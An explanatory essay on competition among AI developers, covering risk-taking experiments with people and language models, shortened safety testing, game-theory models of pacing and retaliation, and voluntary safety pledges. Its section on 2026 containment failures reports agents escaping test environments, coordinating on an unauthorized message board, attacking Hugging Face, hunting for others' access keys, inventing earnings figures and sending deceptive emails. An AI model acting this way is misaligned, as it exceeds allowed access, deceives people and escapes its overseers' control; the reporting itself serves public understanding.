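Playing Unsafe in a single round is enough to beat a careful rival, and it raises a player's expected earnings by more than half even at the highest risk. But if both players keep trying to outdo each other, they can end up with far less than the 59 units that two careful players expect. This dilemma doesn't arise when the maximum risk is 10 percent, because two reckless players then earn slightly more than two careful ones.

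Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but the two groups behaved alike. They also expected people who accepted more risk in a separate gambling task to choose Unsafe more often, but those people did not. The 10 percent group, which they added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often. However, 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

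The finding in the paper's title comes from a post hoc analysis, in which players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). After a round in which only the player had chosen Unsafe, a lead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

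There is better evidence that players copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The effect is smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance in the analysis Domingos and Han planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

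The rules may also partly explain why players who were behind were reckless. Losers never suffered a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher Unsafe payments without risking one. Weak developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model take the biggest risks for much the same reason. A real company that is behind doesn't have this protection, because its model can cause an accident even if it isn't the best on the market.

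The experiment also did not vary competition. Every participant had exactly one rival, and no comparison group faced the same payments and risks alone, so we cannot say how much of the Unsafe play came from having a rival and how much from the higher payment in each round.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models and added versions with three, four and five companies. Each language model played against copies of itself. The table shows how often each one chose Unsafe in the first five rounds of the two-player game. A statistical model then used five pieces of information to predict a player's next choice, and the last column shows how much it relied on one of them, the rival's previous choice.

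| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of the rival's previous choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but it hardly reacted to its rival. Opus 5 nearly always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and Safe when it was high. Its rival was a copy that did the same, so their choices would usually match even if Opus 5 ignored its rival. The figure suggesting that Opus 5 reacts strongly to its rival is therefore misleading.

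People also varied far more than repeated runs of the same model. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play. The human players produced all eleven, while every run of Opus 5 fell into one of two. Simulating an industry with copies of one model would therefore leave out much of the variety that matters in a race, including the one reckless company that leads the others to follow.

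Adding companies had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. GPT-5-nano chose it 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. These numbers are a poor test of whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs changed with the number of companies. When every company was careful, each gained 0.33 units per round with three companies but lost 0.2 with five. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk.

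Data on how companies behave when they fall behind can easily mislead. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it led. When its instructions described it as willing to take large risks, it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when it was last and 63 percent when it led. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal has little to do with how a leader behaves. Unsafe choices move a company forward, so the companies that make them most often tend to become the leaders. The same problem affects the human data, in which winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

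It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The wording of the instructions could also affect a model's choices more than the race itself did. Telling a model to be very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

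Such games can show that people with no ideology, investors or grudge against each other will take risks when the rules reward getting ahead. They can also suggest which information players react to, and here a rival's last move seems to matter more than the size of the danger. But they do not measure how strong these effects are in a company that deliberates for weeks over billions of dollars. The players could not talk, sign an agreement or lose customers, and a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. If it had also harmed the rival and bystanders, as a serious AI accident would, people might have been more careful out of concern for others, or they might equally have stopped being careful because their rival could ruin them anyway.

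### Shorter tests and late paperwork

Shorter safety testing is the best documented case of corner-cutting in the industry. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers of its new model, o3, only days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some of them said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

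METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of AI models, has confirmed part of this. It wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple tools, and that it expected more effort to reveal higher performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Short tests could miss dangerous capabilities. A person who knew the work on GPT-4 said that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

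OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could shorten testing without making it worse, but it doesn't explain why a company would skip a test altogether. OpenAI had promised to check for the worst misuse by giving a model extra training on dangerous material, such as biology that could help someone build a weapon, and then measuring what it could do. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older and weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, gives such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model.

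The motive for shortening the tests is less clear than the fact that they were shortened. A person involved in testing o3 said that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". A company with no rivals would also want to meet demand sooner. Competition adds the fear that customers will go elsewhere in the meantime, but either motive would lead to less testing, so the short tests alone don't show which one was responsible.

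Companies have also released models before publishing the documents that describe their risks. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, labeled as experimental, and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, some weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. A missing document is weaker evidence of corner-cutting than a short test, because a company may have done the work without writing it up, but it keeps outsiders from finding out whether the company did. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own policy required, which OpenAI denies.

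The most direct evidence of a developer putting a deadline ahead of safety comes from inside OpenAI. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) describes emails in which two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, no further security measures followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment.

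These emails are better evidence than a short test alone, because they show people raising a specific safety concern and executives citing the schedule in reply. But rivals may not have set that schedule, since a release date could also come from a sales plan, a promise to investors or a conference. In *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, 杨亮 (2026) reports that Joshua Saxe, an executive at a security company who is judging from outside, thinks OpenAI had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its own systems. OpenAI's spokesman said that the company takes every safety concern seriously, but also that it needed to improve faster.

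### The containment failures of 2026

The escape that followed was the largest of that summer's incidents. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, were taking a test of hacking skill. METR later found that roughly 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over six days in July. About 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

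OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity. Staff on duty traced the activity to agents using the message board to move through the network, but decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The two employees whose warnings were ignored had asked for better monitoring, but in June the monitoring worked and people misjudged what it had found. They may have been influenced by pressure to finish on time, or by the fact that few people had ever seen agents organize themselves in this way.

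In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In one, a model searched public code for other people's access keys and invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. OpenAI attributed the incidents to weak security controls and to models that had improved faster than it expected. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts thought basic precautions could have prevented many of them. If so, the safeguards probably required little effort compared with the harm an incident could do, and leaving them out looks more like neglect than a deliberate sacrifice of safety for speed, though a company in a hurry may neglect more.

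Other developers had similar failures with different causes. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a hacking test and broke into another company's systems because an outside contractor, Irregular, had set up the test wrongly. Irregular described this as the same type of error that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports these cases and another that is especially useful for separating competition from other causes. In July, while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing two models, they took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, including creating false identities and sending deceptive emails, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

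The institute is a government body with no product to sell and no competitors, yet it still failed to keep the models from harming outsiders, so such failures can happen without competition. The comparison is imperfect, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. But it suggests that much of the trouble in 2026 came from testers of all kinds underestimating what the models would do. Even if no one had cut corners, a common rule on speed might still have helped by giving testers more time to learn.

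### Costly restraint

Companies have also given up revenue or time for the sake of safety while their rivals carried on. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release, giving access only to a limited group of organizations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. When several companies sell similar models, each month of such a delay loses the developer sales. But its own staff can still use the model, and a faster start on the next one may be worth more than the lost customers.

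OpenAI stopped some of its work several times. In July it paused a model before release because the model had escaped from a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) distinguishes this incident from the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) reports that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) reports that OpenAI also abandoned the release of a finished version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

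These decisions count against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company cuts corners whatever happens. They fit the more general models well. In those models, a company slows down when it expects to lose more from its next accident than from falling behind, and OpenAI had good reason to fear another accident after the Hugging Face attack. Heads of rival companies were also calling for slower development in September, which made them less likely to exploit a short stop.

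The pauses were also fairly small sacrifices. The September pause lasted eleven days, and OpenAI still placed second in the November ranking. The pause applied to training and evaluation but not to sales. On September 29, during the pause, OpenAI presented a large set of new products at its developer conference, as Basu (2026) describes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It had put off its stock market listing but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. A company that can manage a pause this short may not be able to withstand the years of delay that a common rule would bring in Gan's model.

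Another case shows how little one company's restraint can achieve. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using them and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics thought its terms left wide room for military use. Anthropic lost the department as a customer but gained some business elsewhere, rising to the top of Apple's download charts over the following days. At about the same time, it narrowed the conditions under which its policy would require it to delay a dangerous model.

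### What would they have done without rivals?

Nobody can observe what a company would have done if its rivals had been bound to the same standard, so the evidence has to come from comparisons. Each comparison available so far is incomplete.

OpenAI spent much less time testing o3 than GPT-4, which it tested when it had fewer strong rivals, but its tools, experience and customers also changed over those years. If companies that face the same competition treat safety very differently, competition cannot be the whole explanation. 杨亮 reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of its safety policy, blames OpenAI's incidents partly on poor controls and partly on careless training, though he does not think the other companies are much better. OpenAI had more of these incidents than any other developer, but such counts depend on how hard each company looks for incidents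 and how much it discloses.

A short test or an accident on its own is only weak evidence that a company is cutting corners. Suppose we initially think there is a 50 percent chance that it is. If 90 percent of companies that cut corners run short tests, and 60 percent of the others do too because of better tools or ordinary deadlines, then a short test raises that probability only to 60 percent. A message in which a manager drops a test because a rival is about to launch would be much stronger evidence, since a company without that motive would hardly ever produce one.

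Honest disagreement about risk makes the inference harder still. The staff who let the test continue in June may have believed that the agents were harmless. If so, they would have made the same decision at a company without rivals. But a deadline may also influence what people believe, because it gives them a reason to judge the danger small. A company can then cut corners without anyone there realizing it, and its internal messages would contain no admission.

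Employees who know why a company shortened a test or ignored an alarm may take a risk by speaking about it. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The three say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they repeatedly broke its rules on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three warned that their former colleagues had already become more afraid to speak.

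## Can rivals hold each other back without an outside enforcer?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why such restraint is so hard. Restraint may not require a formal agreement. When companies compete for years, each can be careful as long as its rivals are, and start racing if the others stop being careful.

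### When does a breach pay?

Suppose two developers face the prisoner's dilemma above once a quarter. While both are careful, each earns 6 a quarter. A developer that secretly cuts corners earns 7 a quarter until its rival finds out. From then on, both cut corners and each earns 3. Compared with staying careful, the developer that cheated gains 1 a quarter during the detection lag (the time between a breach and its discovery) and loses 3 a quarter afterward. Game theorists call this threat of permanent retaliation a grim trigger.

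Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit next quarter, and L the detection lag in quarters. Staying careful is worth 6/(1 − δ) and the breach is worth (7 − 4δ^L)/(1 − δ), so the breach doesn't pay if δ^L is at least 1/4. More generally, the breach doesn't pay if δ^L is at least G/(G + P), where G is the quarterly gain from an undetected breach and P is the quarterly loss once the rival retaliates.

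If δ is 0.8, the threat works with a detection lag of up to six quarters. If δ is 0.5, it works only with a lag of up to two, and if δ is 0.2, it fails even when the rival finds out after one quarter. A company may have a low δ because its investors are impatient, or because it expects the race to end soon and cares little about profits that depend on later rounds.

This calculation leaves out two features of AI development. A company that breaks its word builds up a lead that doesn't vanish when its rival retaliates, and retaliating by racing increases the danger to both companies.

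### Pacing and racing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes both. Two companies each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and a company's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant speed g, slower than full speed. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable one passes it, both face a hazard, a yearly rate of disaster that may grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster ends both companies' profits.

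A company's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed, minus β times its rival's. In this example, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, so a company at full speed raises its profit by 30 percent a year if its rival has a speed of zero and by 20 percent if its rival is also at full speed. The safety threshold rises at half of full speed (g = 0.5), and the companies discount future profits at 25 percent a year (r = 0.25).

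Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which a company advances at full speed whatever happens, with pacing, in which it deliberately advances more slowly than it could so that safety work can keep up. Under the pacing strategy, companies that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, both pause until it catches up. If one company is ahead, the other races to draw level, and the leader eventually slows down to let it do so, unless safety is so far behind that the leader prefers to keep racing.

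Suppose the companies are level and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow by 10 percent a year without danger, so each company is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.10), or 6.7 times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow by 20 percent a year but there is a hazard of disaster at rate λ, so each company is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.20 + λ) times its current annual profit. The two values are equal when λ is 0.10 a year. The general formula for this rate is (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard rises during the race, λ is the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard does.

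A higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 here, determines whether always racing is a stable strategy. A company that slows from full speed to the pace of safety loses 15 points of growth. If its rival slows down too, it regains 5 points and loses only 10 overall.

| Effective hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Disaster within five years if both race | Stable strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
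| 8% | 6.7 | 7.7 | 33% | Racing |
| 12% | 6.7 | 5.9 | 45% | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 6.7 | 4.0 | 63% | Pacing |

At a hazard of 8 percent, the companies have no coordination problem because both earn more by racing, even though they accept a one-in-three chance of disaster within five years. Better communication or trust would not change this, and bystanders who wanted them to slow down would need a rule imposed from outside. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that when strategies can depend on the whole history of play, racing is the only possible outcome at low hazards if companies are impatient enough. At a hazard of 8 percent, that would require a discount rate above 42 percent instead of 25.

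At 12 percent, both companies would rather pace, but if each expects the other to race, both will race. The grim trigger can keep them pacing. Each company sees immediately when the other speeds up, so neither can gain a head start by speeding up first, and the threat works whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

At 20 percent, always racing is no longer stable, because a company that is ahead can do better. At the threshold, it can remove the danger by slowing to the pace of safety until its rival catches up. A company level with a racing rival cannot remove the danger by slowing, because the rival would pass the threshold without it.

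When safety research moves faster in this model, companies give up less by holding back, because they can keep pace with safety and still grow quickly. If the threshold rose at 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would fall from 10 and 15 percent to 4 and 6 percent. In Gan's model, better safety methods lost part of their benefit because developers raced faster in response. Better methods can also turn a race into a stable agreement in this model.

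Pacing is harder to start when the companies are already well past the threshold. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, two evenly matched companies facing a constant hazard of 12 percent would pause only if safety could catch up within about seven months. At a hazard of 20 percent, they would pause for up to two years. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, they would keep racing, because they would lose growth during a pause while the danger from their existing models continued.

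### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

Internal deployment can hide a company's progress from its rivals. In another version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each new AI model stays hidden from the rival for a fixed lag and brings neither profit nor danger until it is deployed. A company can then race unseen during the lag. By the time its rival responds, the company has a permanent lead, because both then race at the same speed.

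The longest lag at which pacing can last depends heavily on the hazard. The following figures come from applying their formula to the same example, with a constant hazard.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 10.5% | 8 months |
| 11% | 17 months |
| 12% | 3.2 years |
| 14% | 9.8 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

These lags are long partly because profits in the example change slowly. If all the yearly rates were four times as high, with a hazard of 48 percent instead of 12, the 3.2-year limit would fall to about ten months.

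Fudenberg and Koh's model may also understate what a company can gain by hiding its progress. A hidden AI system can write code and run experiments for its successor, so the company's lead could grow faster than they assume. The system can also do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. This makes racing in secret riskier for the company, and its rival may learn of the breach from an accident.

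Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from binding themselves to reveal their internal progress. A company could do this through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

### Does it help to know more about rivals?

This conclusion seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that developers can become more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. The results differ because developers in the older model choose their safety level only once and can't respond to a rival's choice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, companies can respond, so a company that expects its rival to notice a breach has less to gain from committing one.

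The same disclosure could therefore restrain two companies while they expect to compete for years, but provoke them in the last weeks before one of them wins. Its effect also depends on what the companies disclose. An evaluator might confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how close it is to overtaking the leader.

Even when companies can respond, faster detection doesn't always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops developing stops for good, and the danger ends only when both companies have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at some point. If each finds out only after a delay, each would prefer that the other stop first, because the company that stops loses ground until its rival notices. When detection is slow enough, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome.

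When each company suspects that its rival may never stop, faster detection can prevent them from stopping together. In one example, racing brings disaster at a rate of 100 percent a year, which means a 63 percent chance within the first year, and each company sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If detection takes more than 2.3 years on average, two willing companies can still stop together. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race forever. If it takes less than seven months, racing forever is no longer stable.

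Moderately fast detection is harmful here because a company loses little by waiting. It can keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both do this, neither ever stops. Very fast detection makes stopping first attractive, because a willing rival will soon follow. The hazard in this example is extreme, so the exact times mean little, but the example shows that a small improvement in monitoring could make matters worse if companies deeply distrust each other.

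### Punishments, rewards and pledges

Instead of starting a race, companies can punish a rival more mildly by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to work with it. Han and co-authors have studied such sanctions with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies that have earned others the most instead of calculating their best response.

The basic model comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two players race for a prize. A safe player takes one step per round and an unsafe player takes s steps, but a player who is always unsafe loses everything with probability p. When the prize is near, it outweighs all other earnings. Two unsafe players reach it s times as fast as two safe ones, so on average they earn s(1 − p) times as much per round. Both players therefore do better by playing safe if p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe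 player beats a safe one to the prize, so safe play spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, these boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, players drift into unsafe development, although all of them would earn more if everyone developed safely. Above 78 percent, they come to develop safely on their own. Below 33 percent, they earn more by taking the risk, and Han and colleagues argue that a rule against unsafe development would only hold back innovation.

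Players can also be safe in the first round and then copy their rival's last move, which is a simple form of the retaliation described above. When the prize is near, this strategy doesn't shift either boundary, because an unsafe rival wins before retaliation can hurt it. The strategy helps when the prize is far away and players earn most of their money along the way, particularly if unsafe players are otherwise unlikely to be caught.

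Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added players who slow down an unsafe rival by giving up some of their own speed. A punishment that slows both players equally can still work if it is severe enough. When unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), safe players prevail without punishment only if the risk of disaster, p, is above 78 percent. If safe players punish by taking 0.75 off both players' speeds, that threshold falls to 67 percent, and if the punishment brings both players to a halt, it falls to 33 percent. A punishment that slows the punisher only a little and the target a lot suppresses unsafe play even below 33 percent, where the players would have earned more by taking the risk.

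Rewards avoid this problem. In this version, safe players give up some of their own speed to help other safe players go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Rewards never discourage risk-taking at low values of p, but they usually do less than punishment to prevent unsafe play in the middle range. Players who accept help without giving any always do better than those who give it, so helpers remain rare. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high.

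Voluntary pledges can avoid the same problem without anyone having to know p. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two players can agree beforehand to be safe, and only a player who breaks the agreement can be punished. At low risk, most players refuse to commit and accept the risk. In much of the middle range, the most successful players commit, honor the agreement and punish those who don't. They also play unsafe against anyone who refuses to commit, so a player cannot gain an advantage by staying out. If the punishment is weak, however, some players commit and then cheat.

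All three models measure social welfare by the players' earnings, so "useful" risk-taking means risk-taking that benefits the developers. If a setback also caused bystanders damage equal to the value of the prize, the risk level below which unsafe play is worthwhile would fall from 33 to 17 percent. A sanction that looks excessive when only developers' earnings count may then be about right.

### More companies and false accusations

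The number of companies matters less if each can see everything its rivals do. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies, but Fudenberg and Koh note that its argument works for any number with perfect monitoring. The last company still racing would choose to stop at a certain point. The one before it knows this and stops too, and so on back to the first. If monitoring is delayed or uncertain, each company has to worry about every rival in this chain.

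In the model in *To regulate or not*, adding players widens the range of risk levels at which players act unsafely against their common interest, because one unsafe player is enough to beat all the careful ones. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) found much less unsafe play in networks where a few players have many connections and most have few. This finding offers little reassurance about frontier AI, where a handful of developers all compete directly with each other.

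A company that retaliates by racing endangers everyone, including rivals that kept their word, whereas a price war can be aimed at one seller's customers. The company may also retaliate by mistake. Suppose each honest company has a 2 percent chance each quarter of appearing to cheat, and any suspicion sets off the grim trigger, ending restraint for good. Restraint would last about six years on average with two companies and about 16 months with ten.

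Shorter punishments are more forgiving. In the quarterly prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8, a single quarter of racing is enough to deter a breach that the rival discovers after one quarter. If discovery takes three quarters, the punishment has to last at least two quarters. But unlike a price war, a race leaves the companies with more capable models after it ends. If these models are above the safety threshold, the danger continues.

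### When the threat loses its force

Retaliation works only if the race lasts long enough for it to hurt the cheater. In the forecasts that Gan used, the whole takeoff period lasts 9 to 18 months. If detection takes nine months and the race is over in nine, a company can cheat without ever facing retaliation. A known end date can undermine restraint even earlier. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, nobody has a reason to be careful in that round, because there is no later round in which to punish cheating. Since everyone will cheat in the last round anyway, nobody has a reason to be careful in the round before it either, and so on back to the start. Restraint is easier to sustain if nobody knows when the race will end.

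Promises can also undermine threats. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a convincing promise of caution to slow a company's rivals. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a company that promises to be careful whatever its rival does gives up its power to retaliate, so the rival can cut corners without losing the company's cooperation. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a company becomes less eager to race when its rival is cautious or just sees the rival as easier to beat.

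Racing to punish a rival also hurts the company that does it. In the example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, at a hazard of 12 percent, permanent racing would reduce the punishing company's value from 6.7 to 5.9 times its annual profit. After a breach, both companies would do better to resume pacing, and if the cheat expects this, the threat deters it less. Under the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a company that has fallen behind races only until it catches up, which is easier to believe than a threat to race forever. Above a hazard of 15 percent, a threat of permanent racing isn't believable, because a company with a lead would rather slow down. But companies that agree that the hazard is this high can keep pacing without any threat.

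Rivals may disagree about the size of the hazard. Suppose one company believes it is 20 percent and the other believes it is 8 percent. The second values racing at 7.7 times its annual profit and pacing at 6.7, so it would race even if it fully trusted its rival to slow down. The first company cannot change this by threatening to race, because the second is not afraid of a race.

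## Have the companies kept their voluntary safety pledges?

Companies can punish a rival for breaking a standard only if they agree on what the standard is. Since 2023 the leading developers have put safety commitments in writing, first in promises to governments and then in their own policies. They have kept many of these promises, mostly those that required little sacrifice or that outsiders could easily check. But OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened the promise that matters most in a race, to hold a model back until it is safe enough.

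### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House on July 21, 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. All of them promised to have employees and outsiders attack new models to find flaws, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model parameters from theft and to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, to study the risks to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

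Some pledges were easy to keep. Within a week of making them, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety knowledge. Other pledges were hard to break because they contained no numbers. If a company promises to test its models but doesn't say for how long, it can cut testing from months to days, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and o3, and still keep the promise.

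It was also unclear which models the promises covered. Some applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. If this means the frontier of July 2023, these promises cover almost every major model the leading companies have released since. If it means the frontier when each model is released, they don't cover a model that is second or third best, even if it is only weeks behind the best.

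*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The average was slightly over 50 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model parameters from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

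A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it also scores zero on this test. Apple's result is weak evidence about the race, because Apple was not competing to build the most capable model. OpenAI's high score does not show that the pledge changed its behavior, because it had already published a long report on GPT-4's risks in March 2023, four months before it promised to publish such reports.

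The study mainly criticizes how the commitments were designed. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies carried them out, and two years later it was still often impossible to tell from public information. The study recommended tailoring future commitments to particular companies and writing them so the public can verify them.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu (now called Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy setting the safeguards for each level of model capability, before the next summit in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its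 threshold.

This promise was much firmer than those of 2023. It included a deadline, a document that anyone could look for, and a condition for stopping. But each company set its own thresholds and decided whether it had crossed them. Companies could withhold commercially sensitive details, and they had to explain only "how, if at all," outsiders took part in assessing the risks.

In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published frameworks. Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

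In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also from December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other eleven would have reached only 52 percent. Almost none of the frameworks quantified the risk the company would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

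The criteria are stricter than anything the companies agreed to in Seoul, so a low score does not mean a company broke its promise. But a promise to stop at a threshold does little to constrain a company that never says precisely where the threshold is.

The commitments did give critics a basis for challenging companies. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments. The text requires companies to be open about how they carry out their promises but sets no date for publishing test results, so neither side could prove its case.

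### What happened to the companies' own frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy defined levels of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable, and Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated dangers as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it was rated medium or lower after safeguards.

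Anthropic kept part of its safety policy in May 2025 when it released its new model, Claude Opus 4, under the next level of safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The safeguards included tighter security and filters that block dangerous answers. Filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, so a company concerned only with sales would have had reason to wait until it was sure they were necessary.

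Shortly before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protecting the model's parameters from theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process them. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, noticed and publicized the change. Protecting a model from its own developers is difficult and slows them down, which may be a good reason to drop the requirement, but a company is only loosely bound by a standard it can change just before it applies.

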